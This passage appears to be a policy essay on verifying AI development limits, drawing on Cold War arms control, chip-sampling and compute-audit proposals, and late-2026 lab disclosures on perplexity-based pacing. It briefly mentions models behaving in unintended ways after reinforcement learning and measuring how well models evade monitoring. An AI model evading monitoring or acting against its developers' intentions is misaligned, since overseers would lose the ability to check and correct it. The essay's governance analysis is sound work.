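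States have reason to worry about what inspectors will do with their access. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons after the Gulf War, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier, and their targets included some of those services' buildings.

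### What satellites could count

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected the idea, known as Open Skies, as spying. The Soviet Union had far fewer bombers that could reach its rival than the United States did, and secrecy hid both this weakness and the location of its bases. The plan also offered him little in return, because the United States was already much easier to observe and the plan included no limits on weapons.

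By 1972 the problem was much smaller. In May the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM treaty) and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide weapons from them. This exposed very little that was new, because the satellites had been taking photographs for more than a decade. Both sides also had many missiles in submarines or hardened silos, so a map of their bases was less useful to an attacker than in 1955.

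In 1983 American analysts using satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

But launchers were easier to count by satellite than the warheads on top of them. The United States had offered to ban multiple warheads if inspectors could visit missile sites, but the Soviet Union refused. Both sides then added thousands of warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep. The agreement had moved part of the competition to warheads, which were harder to see.

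This history gives some support to the view that forecasts help diplomacy, because the satellites that disproved the missile gap later made an agreement possible. But the agreement took another decade, and both countries built far more missiles in the meantime.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed the argument about monitoring in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is spread through a country's armed forces and economy. A warship looks different from a merchant ship, so a rival can count warships from a distance. Nuclear material for power stations is harder to tell from material for bombs, but inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little else about a country's armed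 forces.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot tell whether a state is complying without seeing secrets that matter far beyond the agreement. For example, a company's logistics software might also plan military supply routes. To check, inspectors might need the algorithm, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it, which could reveal military weaknesses as well as trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

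They propose instead to make military AI easier to recognise. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that set common standards for AI in weapons, such as separate hardware, particular safety protocols or watermarks that outsiders could check. A state that kept its military systems distinct could then show them to inspectors without opening its whole economy to them. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help cover compliance costs, and bar firms that didn't join from valuable markets.

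The cartel might make a rival less likely to mistake a cargo drone for an attack drone, but it would do little about a race to build the most capable general model. A company could follow every rule about military hardware while racing towards superintelligence in a civilian data centre. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs fairly public. That assumption seems less likely to hold now that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

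But their objection to inspection is weaker if an agreement limits all frontier training, because inspectors would not need to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. They would only need to know how much computing power a model used, and perhaps what kind of work the chips were doing.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check for secret training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run had produced each record. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run.

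The sample has to come from a complete list of chips, though, so Shavit also wanted to track them from the factory. The list would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made in secret. Counting chips also misses improvements in algorithms, much as satellites missed warheads.

### Auditing what the chips are for

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities. Each company would regularly disclose how it divided its computing power between this research, safety research, serving customers and other work, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion",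 in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

The percentage of its computing power that a company uses for capabilities research can show that it is holding back without revealing how strong it is or how its models work. Disclosing this share is therefore a better compromise between transparency and security than most. But if a company tripled its stock of chips while cutting the share from 66% to 20%, it would still have about nine tenths as much computing power for capabilities research as before. An agreement would need to limit total computing power as well as the share, and disclosing the total would reveal more about a company's strength.

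Companies could also misreport their work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen accept that ordinary logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the agreement allowed.

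*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses companies' temptation to relabel capabilities research as something else. The safest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but it would also prevent companies from putting the computing power they saved into safety research. The paper's definition therefore exempts some safety work and product development. It counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing a dangerous one. Westover and Sheffield are willing to ignore work that needs little computing power, which could become a problem if a small experiment, such as a test of a new algorithm, produced a large advance.

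### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival something in exchange for stopping. If it offers money, the commitment problem remains, because a laggard paid in full in advance can keep racing, and a leader that pays every year can stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that sharing technology can sustain an agreement when payments cannot. In their model, two states do research with partly random results, and new technologies sometimes harm both. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The leader has a reason to honor the deal because the laggard keeps learning and could start racing again if the leader broke it. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it does not have to repeat the leader's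 mistakes.

When being first matters a great deal, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, to simplify, that winning the race is worth 100 and that research has everyday uses worth 5 to the laggard even if it loses. The leader can share technology worth up to 40 to the laggard; sharing more would make the laggard strong enough to win anyway. The leader loses half the value of whatever it shares. If the laggard stops, the leader gains whatever chance of winning the laggard gives up.

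| Laggard's chance of winning | What it must receive to stop | Cost to the leader | Leader's gain if it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50 | 25, but above the limit of 40 | 45 | Race |
| 25% | 30 | 15 | 25 | Deal |
| 3% | 8 | 4 | 3 | Race |

A laggard close behind the leader wants more than the leader can safely share. One that is far behind would still do research for its everyday benefits, but the leader has too little to fear from it to share even the small amount it would accept. If research had no everyday benefits, a distant laggard might give up, and Stafford and Trager find that the leader can sometimes avoid a race this way too.

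A forecast of the gap could therefore make a deal more or less likely. If it showed that China was closer to the United States than expected, Washington might find a deal more attractive, but China might decide that it no longer needed one.

In the model, neither side needs perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader would find it hard to hide a discovery while selling products based on it. This argument was more persuasive in 2022, before companies relied so much on unreleased models to build the next ones.

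The main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The promise of civilian help seems to have mattered in Egypt and Ukraine, though American security guarantees to allies also discouraged proliferation. Critics think the help spread knowledge useful for weapons.

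Under the treaty, most members agreed to stay out of a race that a few powers had already finished, whereas the United States and China are both still racing. American knowledge already reaches China through published research and distillation, and if China can get it without promising anything, the United States has less to trade. Stronger security at American laboratories might therefore make a deal easier by giving the United States something to offer, although it would also make Chinese officials more suspicious until the offer came.

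### The proposals of late 2026

Companies in the same country may find agreements easier to check than states do, because they can use the same auditors and courts. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord left enforcement largely to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

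In a more specific proposal on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A language model begins its training by learning to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions remain, so lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. (Researchers often report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which would be about 2.1.) In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5.

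Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the plan on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

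Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he saw three problems with a limit based on loss.

The loss score doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives the essay's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5 on a general capability score that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but gets 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

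A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers did not intend. The SALT agreement caused a similar shift by limiting launchers but not warheads.

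Comparing scores between companies is hard even if nobody cheats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that companies split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 pieces with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 1,250 pieces with an average loss of 1.6. Both predict the page equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0 because perplexity depends on the average loss per piece. An auditor could avoid this problem by giving every model the same secret text and comparing the total losses. Each company would have to share only its total, so its methods would stay secret.

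Such a test would protect trade secrets well but still miss a lot of cheating. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. It would be harder to game all these measures at once than any one alone, but an auditor would need much more access to check them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step towards providing that access. Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could see far more than Anthropic would show OpenAI, and tell rivals only whether Anthropic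 was keeping its commitments. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, along with audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The arrangement depends on evaluators whom every company trusts, and extending it to China would be much harder. Neither government is likely to give the other's experts unrestricted access to its best laboratory, and after Iraq both have reason to be wary of an international inspector. But limits that cover only American companies may not last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious,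 and then to negotiate. If he is right about the time needed, an agreement with China matters most, though it would also be the hardest to verify.

### Reassurance or a target

One company's disclosure has at least led to another's. Anthropic published its curve twelve days after OpenAI did, and Kaplan presented this as reciprocating OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz and others had publicly urged Anthropic to publish, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as trust. By then neither company had committed to a particular limit.

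The figures could still encourage a race, because they mostly show position and speed. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little improvement in the first stage of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an unreleased model. He thinks this should make people more confident that progress is accelerating, though Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. A rival that believed the graph would know what score it had to beat. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes a close race more dangerous.

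In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. This could reassure a competitor that feared a sudden breakthrough. But each company chose what to publish and when, and outsiders cannot compare DeepMind's index with OpenAI's perplexity measure. A company that was pulling ahead might prefer to say nothing, as the advanced laboratories often do in Ding's model.

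The companies' computing budgets could show which effect is stronger. If rivals treated OpenAI's curve as a target, they should have moved computing power towards capabilities research after 22 November, or spent less time testing their next models. If the curve reassured them, those figures should have stayed the same or moved the other way, and the companies should have become more willing to accept limits. Anthropic's published measurements allow part of this comparison for one company, but so much else happened in those weeks that any change would be hard to interpret.

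An auditor holding every company's figures could better test whether disclosure makes rivals speed up by publishing information on randomly chosen dates. Some releases would give each company's position, and others only whether each company was staying within its limits. If rivals sped up after the first kind of release but not the second, companies could keep their positions private and publish only whether they were within their limits.
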